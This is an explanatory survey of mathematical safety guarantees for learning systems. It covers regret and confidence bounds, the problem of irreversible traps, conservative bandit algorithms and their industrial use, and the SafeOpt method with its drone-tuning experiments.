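# What became of provable-guarantee approaches to learning safe behavior

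## What a safety guarantee for a learning system promises

A safety guarantee for a learning system is a mathematical statement that a system that learns from experience will stay within stated limits, either while it learns or once it is in use. Researchers in machine learning, robotics and AI safety have been proving such statements since about 2010. Some put a limit on how much revenue a website can lose while it tests new designs. The most ambitious aim to cover AI systems that act in the world at large. All of them draw on a few ideas about learning by trial, and all face the problem that a learner often has to try an action to find out whether it is dangerous.

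### Learning by trial

In reinforcement learning, a system takes an action, receives a numerical score (the reward) and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. Its policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation. The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, named after slot machines. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes it as a problem with a fixed set of actions, each of which gives a random reward, and a situation that never changes. A company choosing which of several landing pages to show its visitors faces roughly this problem.

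Regret is the reward a learner gives up, in total, compared with always taking the best action. If page A earns 0.8 per visit on average and page B earns 0.5, then sending 100 visitors to page B costs a regret of 30. Over $T$ rounds,

$$R_T = T\mu^* - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{I_t}$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best action and $\mu_{I_t}$ that of the action the learner took in round $t$. Some regret is unavoidable, since nobody can tell page A from page B without showing both. What matters is how fast it grows. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, count a learner as failing unless its regret grows more slowly than $T$, and a good one keeps it to about $\sqrt{T}$ or less. At exactly $\sqrt{T}$, regret is 100 after ten thousand rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the loss per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

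### Confidence bounds

To decide when it has tried an action often enough, a learner needs to know how far its observations could mislead it. Suppose 100 visitors see a new page and 70 of them click. The true click rate could be higher or lower than 0.70. A standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, applies when the observations are independent and lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true rate is then no lower than

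$$\hat\mu - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the observed average and $n$ the number of observations. This is a confidence bound, and δ is the failure probability: the chance, fixed in advance, that the guarantee does not hold. With δ = 0.05 and $n$ = 100 the formula subtracts 0.12, which leaves a lower bound of 0.58. If the page already in use (the baseline policy) has a click rate of 0.55, the company has good grounds to switch. Seven clicks from ten visitors would give the same average and a lower bound of 0.31, which is useless here. Extra certainty is fairly cheap by comparison: cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.001 at 100 visitors lowers the bound only to 0.51.

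The formula assumes that $n$ is fixed in advance, but a learning system decides how often to try an action based on the results so far. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) treats this complication at length. The usual remedy is to divide δ among all the actions and all the rounds, which widens every bound. δ also limits only how often the bound fails, not how much damage a failure causes. The amount of damage matters far more in surgery than when the outcomes are clicks.

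Ordinary bandit algorithms often use the upper bound. They try the action with the highest plausible value, assuming that a disappointing trial does little harm and provides information. Safety methods tend to use the lower bound instead, an approach called pessimism. They judge an action by the worst outcome that is still plausible given the evidence.

### How exploring does harm

Common exploration rules either pick an action at random occasionally or treat untried actions as promising. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a research agenda that made safe exploration one of its five problems, points out that such rules do nothing to avoid danger. A robot helicopter that explores this way may fly into the ground. Engineers can often prevent this with a hard-coded override, such as a routine that gains altitude whenever the helicopter drops too low, but this works only when few things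 can go wrong and the designers know all of them. The paper expresses hope for a more principled approach, since a little prior knowledge is often enough to identify dangerous actions. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

Software agents can also do damage while they train. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the infrastructure the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek uses to train agents, reports that one agent ran a text search across an entire file system and read an obscure system file, triggering a bug that crashed the operating system's kernel. The standard precaution is to let agents explore only where damage does not matter. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says a web agent must train on a sandboxed copy of a site, because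 otherwise it may "fire an irreversible action ten thousand times at 3 a.m."

Sandboxes remove much of the danger, and for many systems they may provide all the safe exploration needed. But simulations omit things, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) argues that a sufficiently general agent will encounter situations in deployment that no laboratory included.

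García and Fernández (2015) gave the first overview of the field in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They defined safe reinforcement learning as learning policies that maximize expected reward in problems where it is important to perform reasonably or respect safety constraints during learning, afterwards or both. They sorted the methods into two families. The first changes the learner's goal, for instance by scoring a policy on its worst outcome or penalizing variable results. The second keeps the goal but changes how the learner explores, using outside knowledge or a measure of risk. They found that with most methods in the first family, the learner still enters dangerous situations repeatedly until its estimates settle, so learning can be unsafe even if the final policy is safe.

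A year later, Wu and colleagues remarked that no earlier approach had addressed safe exploration theoretically. That gives too little credit to at least one method in the survey. Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel had already restricted a learner to policies that keep it able to return to its starting point with a probability the user sets.

### Two unmarked buttons

A learner faces two unmarked buttons. One gives a reward of 1 in every round it is pressed. The other breaks the machine, and the reward is then 0 in every later round, whatever the learner does. Pressing neither button in a round also gives a reward of 0 and reveals nothing.

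Let $p$ be the probability that the learner's first press is on the left button. The learner has no information, so $p$ is the same whichever button is the good one. If the good button is on the left, the learner breaks the machine with probability $1-p$, and its expected regret over $T$ rounds is at least $(1-p)T$. If the good button is on the right, its expected regret is at least $pT$. These two bounds add up to $T$, so the larger is at least $T/2$. Never pressing anything gives a regret of $T$ in both cases. Every method therefore has regret proportional to $T$ in at least one of the two cases, however much computing power it uses.

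*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses essentially this pair of mirror-image worlds, which Plaut and colleagues call the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The broken machine is a trap, meaning a state or loss from which a learner cannot recover. A confidence bound does not protect against a trap, because the bound requires trials and the learner may not recover from the first one. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) suggests that theory about irreversible losses has remained scarce because it is unclear how an agent should learn about an action without trying it.

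*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a similar result for a very general class of agents, so the problem is not just an artifact of the example. Assuming that no course of action brings near-maximal reward forever, an agent that is certain to end up acting optimally in any computable environment has to keep trying everything. With probability 1, it will then either destroy itself or become incapacitated, which means reaching a point where it no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself. The theorem applies to agents that rule out no computable environment in advance, and real systems usually start with some knowledge, but it still gives reason to doubt that the problem will fade as learners get more capable.

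Much of learning theory avoids all this by assuming that traps do not exist. In *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, Ryabko and Hutter (2008) made the assumption precise by defining an environment as "recoverable" if, after any finite sequence of actions, the learner can still reach the best long-run average reward. Other work makes the assumption implicitly, through its definition of success. Some theorems compare a learner only with the best it could do from its present position. By that standard, a learner that has just broken the machine is performing perfectly, because it has no better option left. Kosoy finds the same loophole in some guarantees for learning in repeated episodes.

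### What each approach adds

García and Fernández concluded that a learner in a high-risk environment cannot completely avoid bad situations without outside knowledge. Approaches to safe learning differ mainly in where they get that knowledge.

Conservative bandits assume bounded losses and a known safe baseline. The learner uses the baseline to build up a surplus of reward, which lets it try other actions that might do worse. SafeOpt, a method for tuning machines, assumes a smooth function, meaning that similar settings give similar results. It starts from a safe setting and works outward. Moldovan and Abbeel's approach needs a model, given or learned, of how actions change the situation. High-confidence policy evaluation, a family of statistical tests, relies on past data from actions someone else has already taken.

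Quantilizers assume a trusted base distribution, which is a source of actions such as ordinary human behavior, and keep the system from straying far from it. Delegative reinforcement learning assumes a helper who knows enough to avoid the traps. Guaranteed safe AI requires the most, because it needs a mathematical description of how actions affect the world, called a world model, that is good enough to work out what an action does before anyone takes it.

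Each of these assumptions matters, and even several together may not be enough. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a learner that can either act or abstain for a reward of 0. It assumes that acting has a positive reward in one familiar situation and that there is a limit on how quickly the reward can change as situations become less familiar, but it puts no limit on the size of losses. If situations can be unfamiliar enough, a learner that always acts in the first round, as standard bandit algorithms do, can have infinite expected regret from that one decision. If every situation it meets is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than time. Liaw and Plaut give a cautious algorithm that succeeds when situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The option to abstain and the limit on how quickly rewards change therefore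 help only if some of the situations the learner meets are close to what it knows.

### Proofs about algorithms, data and code

The word "guarantee" covers several kinds of result, and it is easy to credit one with the strengths of another.

A proof about an algorithm holds before any data arrive. Wu and colleagues prove that their learning rule keeps its losses within a set limit, with probability at least $1-\delta$, in every environment where average rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the random noise is well behaved. The owner of a website cannot learn from the theorem whether the site meets these conditions, or whether the programmers implemented the rule correctly.

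The lower bound of 0.58 in the landing-page example is a statistical bound computed from data on 100 visitors to one page. It is useful only while later visitors resemble those 100, and the company has to collect new data if it redesigns the page.

A proof about a finished program shows that the program has some property on every permitted input, for example that it never writes outside its own memory. Such a proof needs no sample, and often no δ. It covers only what is in its safety specification, which is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. It is harder to state mathematically that a program never harms a patient than that it never writes outside its memory.

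A proof about the learning algorithm, the policy or the code does not automatically carry over to the other two. Even if a theorem gives strong guarantees for an algorithm, the algorithm can produce a policy that nobody has proved anything about, and code without bugs can still run a bad policy.

### Five questions for every case

1. **What does the theorem guarantee?** Never entering a trap is a much stronger promise than low average loss, which can leave room for one disaster among many good rounds. A promise that holds at every moment is also stronger than one that holds only at the end.
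2. **Relative to what?** The comparison may be with the best possible policy, the baseline policy or a human helper. Plaut and colleagues measure regret against a mentor, so their guarantee is only as good as the mentor.
3. **Under which assumptions?** It matters whether they are plausible, and also whether a user could check them before relying on the result. A theorem may require a limit on how fast danger can rise that nobody knows how to measure.
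4. **At what cost?** The price may be reward, data, computing time or a helper's attention. Liaw and Plaut's regret bound worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions that describe a situation, so by their own account it means most when there are few.
5. **Who used it?** Many of these methods come with a simulation that their inventors ran, which is weak evidence that anyone else would want them. Real deployments were rare in the early literature. García and Fernández report one from 2010, in which Naoki Abe and colleagues used constrained reinforcement learning to optimize tax collection at New York State's Department of Taxation and Finance. The legal, business and resource limits in that system were fixed and known at each round of learning, so it never had to discover them by breaking them.

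## Conservative bandits, which limit losses against an existing policy

A conservative bandit is a learning algorithm that may try new actions only while its total reward stays close to what an existing policy would have earned. Wu and colleagues introduced the problem with a fictional company, Zonlex, whose engineers have refined its landing page for years. The manager suspects that another page would earn far more and has heard that bandit algorithms could find it. But Zonlex needs cash to operate, so it cannot afford to be more than 10% below its current revenue at any point. Ordinary bandit algorithms experiment most at the start, when Zonlex has nothing saved up to cover the losses.

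Let $\mu_0$ be the average reward of the existing page (the default), and let α be the fraction of revenue the company is willing to risk, here 0.1. The requirement is

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\mu_{I_s} \;\ge\; (1-\alpha)\,\mu_0\,t \qquad \text{for every round } t$$

where $\mu_{I_s}$ is the average reward of the page shown in round $s$. The words "for every round" made the problem new. Tor Lattimore, one of the paper's authors, had already designed algorithms that met such a requirement at a fixed date in the future, but they could fall well below it on the way.

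### How Conservative UCB works

The paper's algorithm, Conservative UCB, keeps track of a surplus called the budget: the total average reward so far, minus 90% of what the default would have earned. The company is within its limit as long as the budget is not negative. In each round the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes an upper and a lower confidence bound on the average reward of every alternative page.
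2. It picks the page with the highest upper bound as its candidate. The standard algorithm UCB (short for upper confidence bound) would simply show this page.
3. It works out what the budget would be after showing the candidate, valuing every trial of a new page, past or present, at that page's current lower bound.
4. If the result is zero or more, it shows the candidate. Otherwise it shows the default.

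Suppose the default earns 0.5 per visit. Zonlex then needs 0.45 per visit, so each visit to the default adds 0.05 to the budget. An untried page might earn nothing, so the algorithm has to deduct the full 0.45 from the budget for each trial. It therefore takes nine default visits to build up enough budget for one trial. Over those ten visits Zonlex earns at least 4.5, which is 90% of the 5 it would have earned from the default.

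As evidence raises a page's lower bound, each trial uses less of the budget. At a lower bound of 0.3, a trial uses 0.15, which is what three default visits add. Above 0.45, trials add to the budget and the algorithm can show the page freely. Reaching that point takes many trials, though. One of the paper's simulations has four alternatives and a failure probability δ of 1 in 10,000. With those settings and the tighter of the paper's two confidence bounds, a page with an observed average of 0.6 needs 48 trials before its lower bound rises above zero, and nearly 800 before it passes 0.45.

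The safety proof is short. With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the confidence bounds hold in every round. When they do, the true budget is at least as large as the one the algorithm computes. The algorithm never takes a step that would make the computed budget negative, so the true budget never becomes negative either.

### What the limit costs

Most of the work in the paper goes into the regret. With $K$ alternatives over $T$ rounds, it is at most of order

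$$\sqrt{TKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

where $L$ grows no faster than the logarithm of $T$. Plain UCB already has regret of the order of $\sqrt{TKL}$, so the price of caution is the added $KL/(\alpha\mu_0)$. Over a long enough period this becomes a small part of the total.

A cruder method, BudgetFirst, shows the default until its permitted loss is large enough to cover the worst regret UCB could incur over the whole period, and then runs UCB without further checks. Its worst-case regret is roughly UCB's multiplied by $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, a factor of 20 for Zonlex, which is why a penalty added to UCB's regret is preferable. Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better than Conservative UCB. Provided the default reward is not too close to 0 or 1, any method that respects the limit must, in some environment, have regret of at least the order of $K/(\alpha\mu_0)$ or $\sqrt{KT}$,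 whichever is larger. Conservative UCB matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor.

These bounds describe growth rates, and their constants are large. In the paper's simulations, the default earns 0.5, the best alternative 0.6 and three others 0.4. With α = 0.1 and ten thousand rounds, the penalty term in the detailed version of the bound exceeds 5,000. Showing the default in every round would give a regret of only 1,000. At this scale the regret bound is useless to Zonlex, although the limit on losses still holds.

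The simulations, which averaged about 4,000 runs for each data point, went better than that. Regret rose as α approached zero, but with α = 0.1 Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as plain UCB. Knowing the default's average reward in advance, rather than having to learn it, made fairly little difference. One of Lattimore's earlier algorithms had clearly lower regret because it was free to explore early, but it broke the limit in the early rounds. The lower bound applies even to a company that checks its revenue only on the last day, so in theory checking every round instead of once does not change how regret grows. In the simulations, though, keeping to the limit in every round clearly increased regret.

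All of this assumes that each page's average reward stays fixed. Wu and colleagues also study the case where rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round. The penalty in that case grows with the square of $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, and they could not tell whether a better algorithm would avoid this growth.

### Different users, and better bookkeeping

*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extended the idea to settings such as personalized advertising, where different users see different things. The paper describes each combination of user and action by a list of $d$ numbers and assumes that the average reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, with unknown weights. A trial on one user therefore provides information about others. The paper's algorithm, CLUCB, tries a promising action only if the revenue limit would hold under the worst weights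 still consistent with the data. The paper proves a bound on the number of rounds in which CLUCB falls back on the baseline. This bound does not grow with time, but it grows roughly with the square of $d$. The paper also justifies caution on the practical grounds that a manager will shut down a learner that loses too much, no matter how well it would eventually have performed.

Both algorithms were more cautious than they needed to be. In *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits*, Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) observed that the algorithms often play the baseline for a very long time before they explore. To find out why, they simulated a version of Conservative UCB that was given its true budget. Its regret was almost the same as that of unrestricted UCB, so nearly all the extra regret in that test came from underestimating the budget rather than from the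 revenue limit itself.

Their replacement, CLUCB2, makes two changes. It counts the rewards it has received, minus a margin for chance, instead of adding up a pessimistic value for every past trial. And when the most promising action is too risky, it picks the most promising action that keeps losses within the limit, using the baseline only if no such action exists. On each of 70 randomly generated problems with ten actions and a 5% limit, these changes cut regret by more than 51%. They also cut it by more than half in a test on a public collection of joke ratings.

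Garcelon and colleagues also questioned whether the limit needs to hold at every moment, since a manager might check the figures only every few days. If the checks are far enough apart, the extra regret from caution disappears from their bound. However, the learner must be given the schedule. If checks can come at any time, it must be as cautious as before.

### When actions change the situation

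In a bandit problem, the default policy is always available, and using it always adds to the budget for losses. Neither is certain in reinforcement learning, where an action also affects what happens next. Suppose a warehouse tries ordering less stock and its shelves run empty. Returning to the old ordering rule does not immediately restore the old revenue, because that rule normally starts from full shelves. For a while, the company may fall further behind what it would have earned without the experiment.

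*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, a companion paper by the same team (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020), addresses this problem. It compares the learner with a baseline that has run undisturbed from the beginning. Before adopting a new policy, the paper's algorithm, CUCRL2, estimates the least that the policy could earn, allowing for losses while the system adjusts. The team tested it on a simulated stock-control problem with room for six items, where the baseline earned 0.565 per step and the best policy 0.603. Over the first 15,000 steps, CUCRL2 never broke the limit, whereas UCRL2, the standard algorithm it builds on, did so a significant share of the time, especially when the limit was tight.

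The guarantee is weaker than it is for bandits. The learner may have to follow the baseline for on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ steps, and the proof needs the environment to be ergodic, meaning that under any policy the system keeps returning to every possible state within a finite average time. The theorem therefore doesn't cover environments with traps, where exploration can do the most harm. The paper leaves open whether conservative exploration needs such a strong assumption. Tasks that restart from the same point after a fixed number of steps are much easier because each restart undoes the damage. In these tasks, the number of episodes in which the learner follows the baseline grows only logarithmically.

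### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers have mostly tried to make the methods less conservative. Cheng (2026), in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines*, found one source of unnecessary caution when the baseline's own reward is uncertain. Suppose the baseline earns between 0.4 and 0.6, the company will accept a 5% loss, and the learner is considering an action identical to the baseline. An algorithm that bounds the two rewards separately compares the action's worst case, 0.4, with 95% of the baseline's best case, 0.57, and rejects the action, even though it would earn exactly as much as the baseline.

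Cheng's algorithm bounds the difference between the two directly, and it can also reassess earlier trials as its estimates improve. In simulations of 200 rounds, a learner using separate bounds fell back to the baseline in 88% of rounds when the historical data covered a variety of actions, and in 94% when they covered only the baseline. With both improvements, these figures fell to 0.5% and 12%. None of the safe versions broke the limit, while an unrestricted learner broke it in 16% of runs with baseline-only data. The simulated rewards followed the linear model that the method assumes, and Cheng notes that the study does not establish how the algorithm would perform on live retail traffic.

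The gap between 0.5% and 12% reflects the fact that data about the baseline provide little information about anything else, which better bookkeeping cannot change. In *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm*, Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) study choices built from parts, such as a route made up of roads. They give an algorithm whose expected loss against the baseline grows only logarithmically with time, even if an adversary sets the losses, as long as the baseline already uses every part now and then. They prove that without that condition, keeping the loss so small can force regret of order $T/\log T$ against the best choice, which is hardly better than learning nothing.

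Recommender systems face this constantly, because new items have no history. In *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning*, Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues (2025) built a recommender that learns from stored data and must, with high statistical confidence, perform at least 95% as well as the current system. They tested it on film ratings, with 800 films that the current system could recommend and 200 new ones. It never broke the limit, but it "hardly chooses novel actions", even when the current system was far worse than picking films at random and there was little to lose.

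A second experiment, on matching labels to documents, compared the safe recommender with a simple rule that follows the current system 95% of the time and picks a random new item the other 5%. When the current system was close to optimal, only 1.1% of the safe recommender's choices were new, compared with 5% for the simple rule, and neither broke the limit in any of 30 runs. Kiyohara and colleagues then let their recommender update itself over five rounds of deployment and use the surplus from earlier rounds for exploration. That raised the share of new items to 2.4%, with violations in two of the 30 runs. Their method looked better when the current system was poor. In a single deployment, it chose new items about 9% of the time and earned more than the current system, which the simple rule did not.

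Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer (2026), in *SHPRR*, instead ask how best to use a fixed allowance of losses to find the best of several candidates. Their algorithm tests all the candidates, drops the weaker half and repeats. Losses per trial are highest early on, while the poor candidates are still being tested, so the algorithm assigns more of the allowance to the early rounds. It did at least as well as existing methods on synthetic and real data.

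### How companies limit exploration

There appears to be no published account of a company running a conservative bandit on live customers, though researchers at Adobe and Facebook wrote some of the main papers. The evidence for these algorithms comes from simulations and stored data. *Conservative Exploration using Interleaving* (2018) said that bandit algorithms in general "have not been widely adopted in production systems". Large companies have since built platforms for adaptive experiments but control the risks by other means.

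The simplest approach is to limit how much of the traffic an experiment receives. *PIE* (2023) describes an experiment on the video service Facebook Watch that limited exploratory videos to roughly 6% of what users in the test were shown. If rewards cannot be negative, a company that sends 10% of its visitors to untested pages will on average keep at least 90% of its default revenue, however bad those pages are. This guarantee requires no confidence bounds or assumptions about noise, only that the test does not affect the other visitors. Conservative UCB begins the same way, since one trial for every nine default visits is a 10% share. Its advantage comes later, when it can use what it has learned to explore more and move traffic to a better page. With a fixed share, somebody has to decide when to end the test, and Wu and colleagues point out that this is delicate when the best pages perform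 similarly.

Companies can also stop a test early. Nouli and colleagues note that an A/B test, which randomly divides visitors between two versions, cannot run to its planned size once its total losses pass a strict threshold. A stopping rule takes effect only after the money is lost, but this hardly matters for a website, because each visitor is worth little and losses exceed the threshold only slightly.

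Kalagarla, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TSMOO*, describe a more elaborate process from their work at Amazon. For about two weeks, an adaptive algorithm tests up to 40 versions and shifts traffic away from the weak ones, while the existing version keeps a fixed share, such as 10%, for comparison. The best versions then go through an ordinary A/B test of about four weeks. A version can launch only if its estimated probability of being an improvement passes a threshold, for instance 66%, on every metric. This helps prevent the launch of a worse version, but it doesn't cap the revenue lost during the first two weeks.

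Google uses a different kind of limit in a large recommender system. *ACT* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that keeps secondary metrics above minimum levels, called guardrails, while the system maximizes its main objective. The software searches for the smallest change in settings that brings the metrics back above their guardrails, and it retrains continuously as users change.

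Companies rarely explain why they passed over a method, but the Amazon paper suggests some likely reasons. Visitors react to novelty at first and then settle down, spending varies with the day of the week and with sales events, and a launch depends on several metrics. But conservative UCB assumes a single metric and constant average rewards. It also starts slowly, and a fixed traffic share gives much the same protection with far less effort. These drawbacks probably explain the lack of adoption better than doubts about the theorem do.

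### Why the guarantee does not cover catastrophe

Deducting only 0.45 from the surplus for each trial depends on the assumption that average rewards are never below zero. If a single trial could cause a loss of 1,000, on a scale where the default earns 0.5 per visit, Zonlex would need about 20,000 default visits to build up enough surplus to cover it. If the possible loss were unlimited, no surplus would be enough.

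The rule also lets good rounds offset bad ones, which is sensible for revenue but indefensible for patients. If a hospital applies the rule with α = 0.1 to a standard treatment that works for half of its patients, the budget after 900 patients on that treatment is 45. The hospital may then give the next 100 patients something that never works, because the overall total would still be 90% of the default.

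Some researchers have responded with a stricter rule. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) and Lin and Moothedath's *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) require the expected reward to reach a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the baseline's in every round, so a learner cannot use gains from earlier rounds to offset a bad one. Lin and Moothedath's learner starts exploring by making small random changes to the baseline action. This works only where actions can vary by small degrees and the effect on the reward is predictable. Because the rule still constrains only the average reward, an action that is usually excellent but very occasionally disastrous can satisfy it.

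None of these rules helps with a trap. Suppose the learner with the two unmarked buttons also has a safe button that earns 0.5. Under Conservative UCB, nine presses of the safe button earn enough to allow one press of an unmarked one. If that press breaks the machine, the safe button stops earning too, and the total drops below 90% of the default in the next round. The theorem assumes that every action keeps the same average reward whatever the learner has done before, so it does not apply to this machine.

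## SafeOpt, which tunes a machine within a safety limit

SafeOpt is an algorithm for tuning a machine without testing any setting whose value falls below a fixed threshold. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues presented it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), and designed it partly with spinal cord injuries in mind. Doctors can stimulate an injured spinal cord through implanted electrodes in many patterns, some of which help the patient recover and some of which hurt. Every test has to meet the threshold by itself because SafeOpt, unlike a conservative bandit, cannot offset a painful session with good ones.

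The machine has a finite list of settings, and an unknown function $f$ gives the average result of each. In round $t$ the algorithm picks a setting $x_t$ and observes $f(x_t)$ plus some random noise. It looks for the setting with the highest value, subject to

$$f(x_t) \ge h \qquad \text{for every round } t$$

where $h$ is the threshold. At least one safe setting is known at the start. SafeOpt can move on from there because it assumes that similar settings give similar results.

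### Predicting the result of an untested setting

SafeOpt predicts with Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that suits problems that allow only a few tests. The method starts from a probability distribution over all the curves that $f$ might be, with smooth curves more likely than jagged ones. Each measurement then makes the curves that pass far from it less likely. For every setting, the method gives a mean, which is its best guess, and a standard deviation, which is small near tested settings and large far from them.

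A formula called the kernel determines how much one test changes the estimates for other settings. In the simplest case, its value is 1 for two identical settings and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. Suppose that before any tests, every setting has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the noise has a variance of 0.01. The first test gives a result of 2. A setting whose kernel value with the tested one is $k$ then has a mean of $2k/1.01$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-k^2/1.01}$. A similar setting with $k=0.9$ has a mean of 1.78 and a standard deviation of 0.45. A dissimilar setting with $k=0.2$ has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.98, so it is almost as uncertain as before.

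With a fixed kernel, the standard deviation depends only on where the tests took place, not on the measured result of 2. If $f$ is much rougher than the kernel implies, the standard deviation will be too small, and surprising measurements will not correct it. The user has to allow for this separately by multiplying the standard deviation by a width factor β. The confidence bounds at a setting $x$ are then $\mu(x) \pm \beta\,\sigma(x)$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Most of the trouble with SafeOpt comes from the choice of β.

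### How the safe set grows

In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It updates the lower and upper confidence bounds of every setting.
2. It enlarges the set of settings it considers safe. Let $\ell(x)$ be the lower bound at a safe setting $x$, and let $L$ be the most that $f$ can change per unit of distance. Another setting $x'$ counts as safe if $\ell(x) - L\,d(x,x') \ge h$, where $d$ is the distance between the two.
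3. It picks out the safe settings that are worth testing. These are the ones that might turn out to be the best, and the ones that might enlarge the safe set if their results are good.
4. It tests whichever of these has the widest gap between its bounds.

Suppose a machine has a dial that runs from 0 to 15 in steps of 0.2, and its score must not fall below 50. The engineers know that 5 is a safe position and that the score changes by at most 10 points per unit. After several tests at 5, the mean there is 68 and the standard deviation is 2. With β = 3, the lower bound is 62. That is 12 points above the limit, and a drop that large takes at least 1.2 units, so every position from 3.8 to 6.2 is safe.

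The two ends of this range are its most uncertain points. At 6.2 the mean might be 66 and the standard deviation 5, which puts the bounds at 51 and 81. SafeOpt tests that position, several times if necessary, until the mean is, say, 70 and the standard deviation 2. The lower bound is now 64, and with 14 points to spare the safe range extends to 7.6. Tests at 3.8 might go less well and give a mean of 58 and a standard deviation of 2. The lower bound there is 52, which leaves only 2 points to spare, and because a smaller margin allows a smaller extension, the range grows by a single step on that side, to 3.6.

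This depends on the engineers being right that the score changes by at most 10 points per unit. If it can change by 15, the score could be as low as 44 at 6.2, and the first test there would be unsafe.

SafeOpt also cannot cross a range of unsafe settings to reach safe ones on the other side. If the score drops well below 50 between 9 and 11 and the best position is 13, the algorithm will never find it. Sui and colleagues therefore compare SafeOpt with the best setting reachable from the starting point through a chain of safe steps. Reaching even that setting can require deliberately testing low-scoring settings at the edge of the safe set. In their simulations, a simpler method that always tested the safe setting with the highest upper bound sometimes neglected these edge settings, so it never discovered what lay beyond them and got stuck.

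### The guarantee and the width factor

Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, both every setting SafeOpt tests is safe and, after a limited number of rounds, its recommended setting is nearly as good as the best one it could safely reach. The failure probability $\delta$ covers the entire run, however long, which is a much stronger guarantee than a small chance of failure in each test. But as with conservative bandits, the guarantee covers only average results, so a single noisy outcome can still fall below the threshold.

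The theorem assumes a safe starting point, a known limit $L$ on the rate of change, and noise of limited size. It also assumes a known upper bound $B$ on the norm of $f$ in a "reproducing kernel Hilbert space". This is the space of functions that one can build by adding up bumps, each shaped like the kernel and multiplied by some weight. The norm measures how large and how rough the resulting function is:

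$$\|f\|^2 = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i a_j\, k(x_i,x_j)$$

where $a_i$ is the weight of the bump centered at $x_i$. A single bump of height 3 has a norm of 3. Two bumps of heights 3 and 4, far apart, have a norm of 5. To make a function that rises and falls sharply within the width of one bump, one needs large positive and negative weights that nearly cancel out. Such a function can have a very large norm even if its values stay small.

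The bound $B$ enters the width factor. In the original paper, with β written as the number of standard deviations,

$$\beta_t^2 = 2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ tests could provide about $f$. The 300 makes this formula almost unusable. Take δ = 0.01 and $\gamma_t = 1$, which is generous, since a single test with a noise variance of 0.01 can already provide 2.3. In the first round β is then at least 171. In the dial example, with a standard deviation of 2, the lower bound would be more than 340 points below the mean, and the algorithm would need an enormous number of tests before it could leave position 5.

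Chowdhury and Gopalan proved a much tighter version in 2017:

$$\beta_t = B + R\sqrt{2\left(\gamma_{t-1} + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}$$

where $R$ measures the size of the noise. When the noise is small, β is only slightly larger than $B$. But it can never be smaller, so a function with a norm of 10 needs a β above 10.

### Flights, and one crash

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded data rather than on patients. One data set came from 351 stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. SafeOpt explored a large part of the reachable electrode configurations and very rarely chose an unsafe one, while an ordinary algorithm soon broke the limit.

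Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, applied the method to a real machine, a small commercial drone with four rotors. Their version drops the rate limit $L$ and accepts a setting as safe when its own lower bound clears the threshold. They proved that this preserves the safety guarantee as long as β is valid, so the safety of this version depends heavily on $B$. However, the algorithm may no longer find the best reachable setting.

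The first task was to tune two numbers in the controller that moves the drone sideways by one meter. The team deliberately included values that were certain to cause a crash. In 30 experiments the algorithm tested no unsafe setting and turned a poor controller into a fast and smooth one. In a later task the drone flew in circles, and the algorithm safely raised its speed from 1 to 1.8 meters per second.

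One run did end in a serious crash, while the algorithm was tuning a more sophisticated controller. The team had at first defined safety only as following the target position closely. Aggressive settings do that well, but they also amplify measurement noise, which can make the drone crash. Once the team added a limit on how fast the drone could rotate, the algorithm stopped before it reached the dangerous settings. The crash is weak evidence about the statistics, because the error was in the safety specification, which no choice of β would have fixed.

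The drone flew with β = 2, a value that does not come from the theorem. Berkenkamp and colleagues conceded that a constant β roughly limits the chance of failure in each test rather than over the whole run. If each of 30 independent tests has a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 26%. Thirty safe experiments are also too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly 10% per test, if the experiments are treated as independent.

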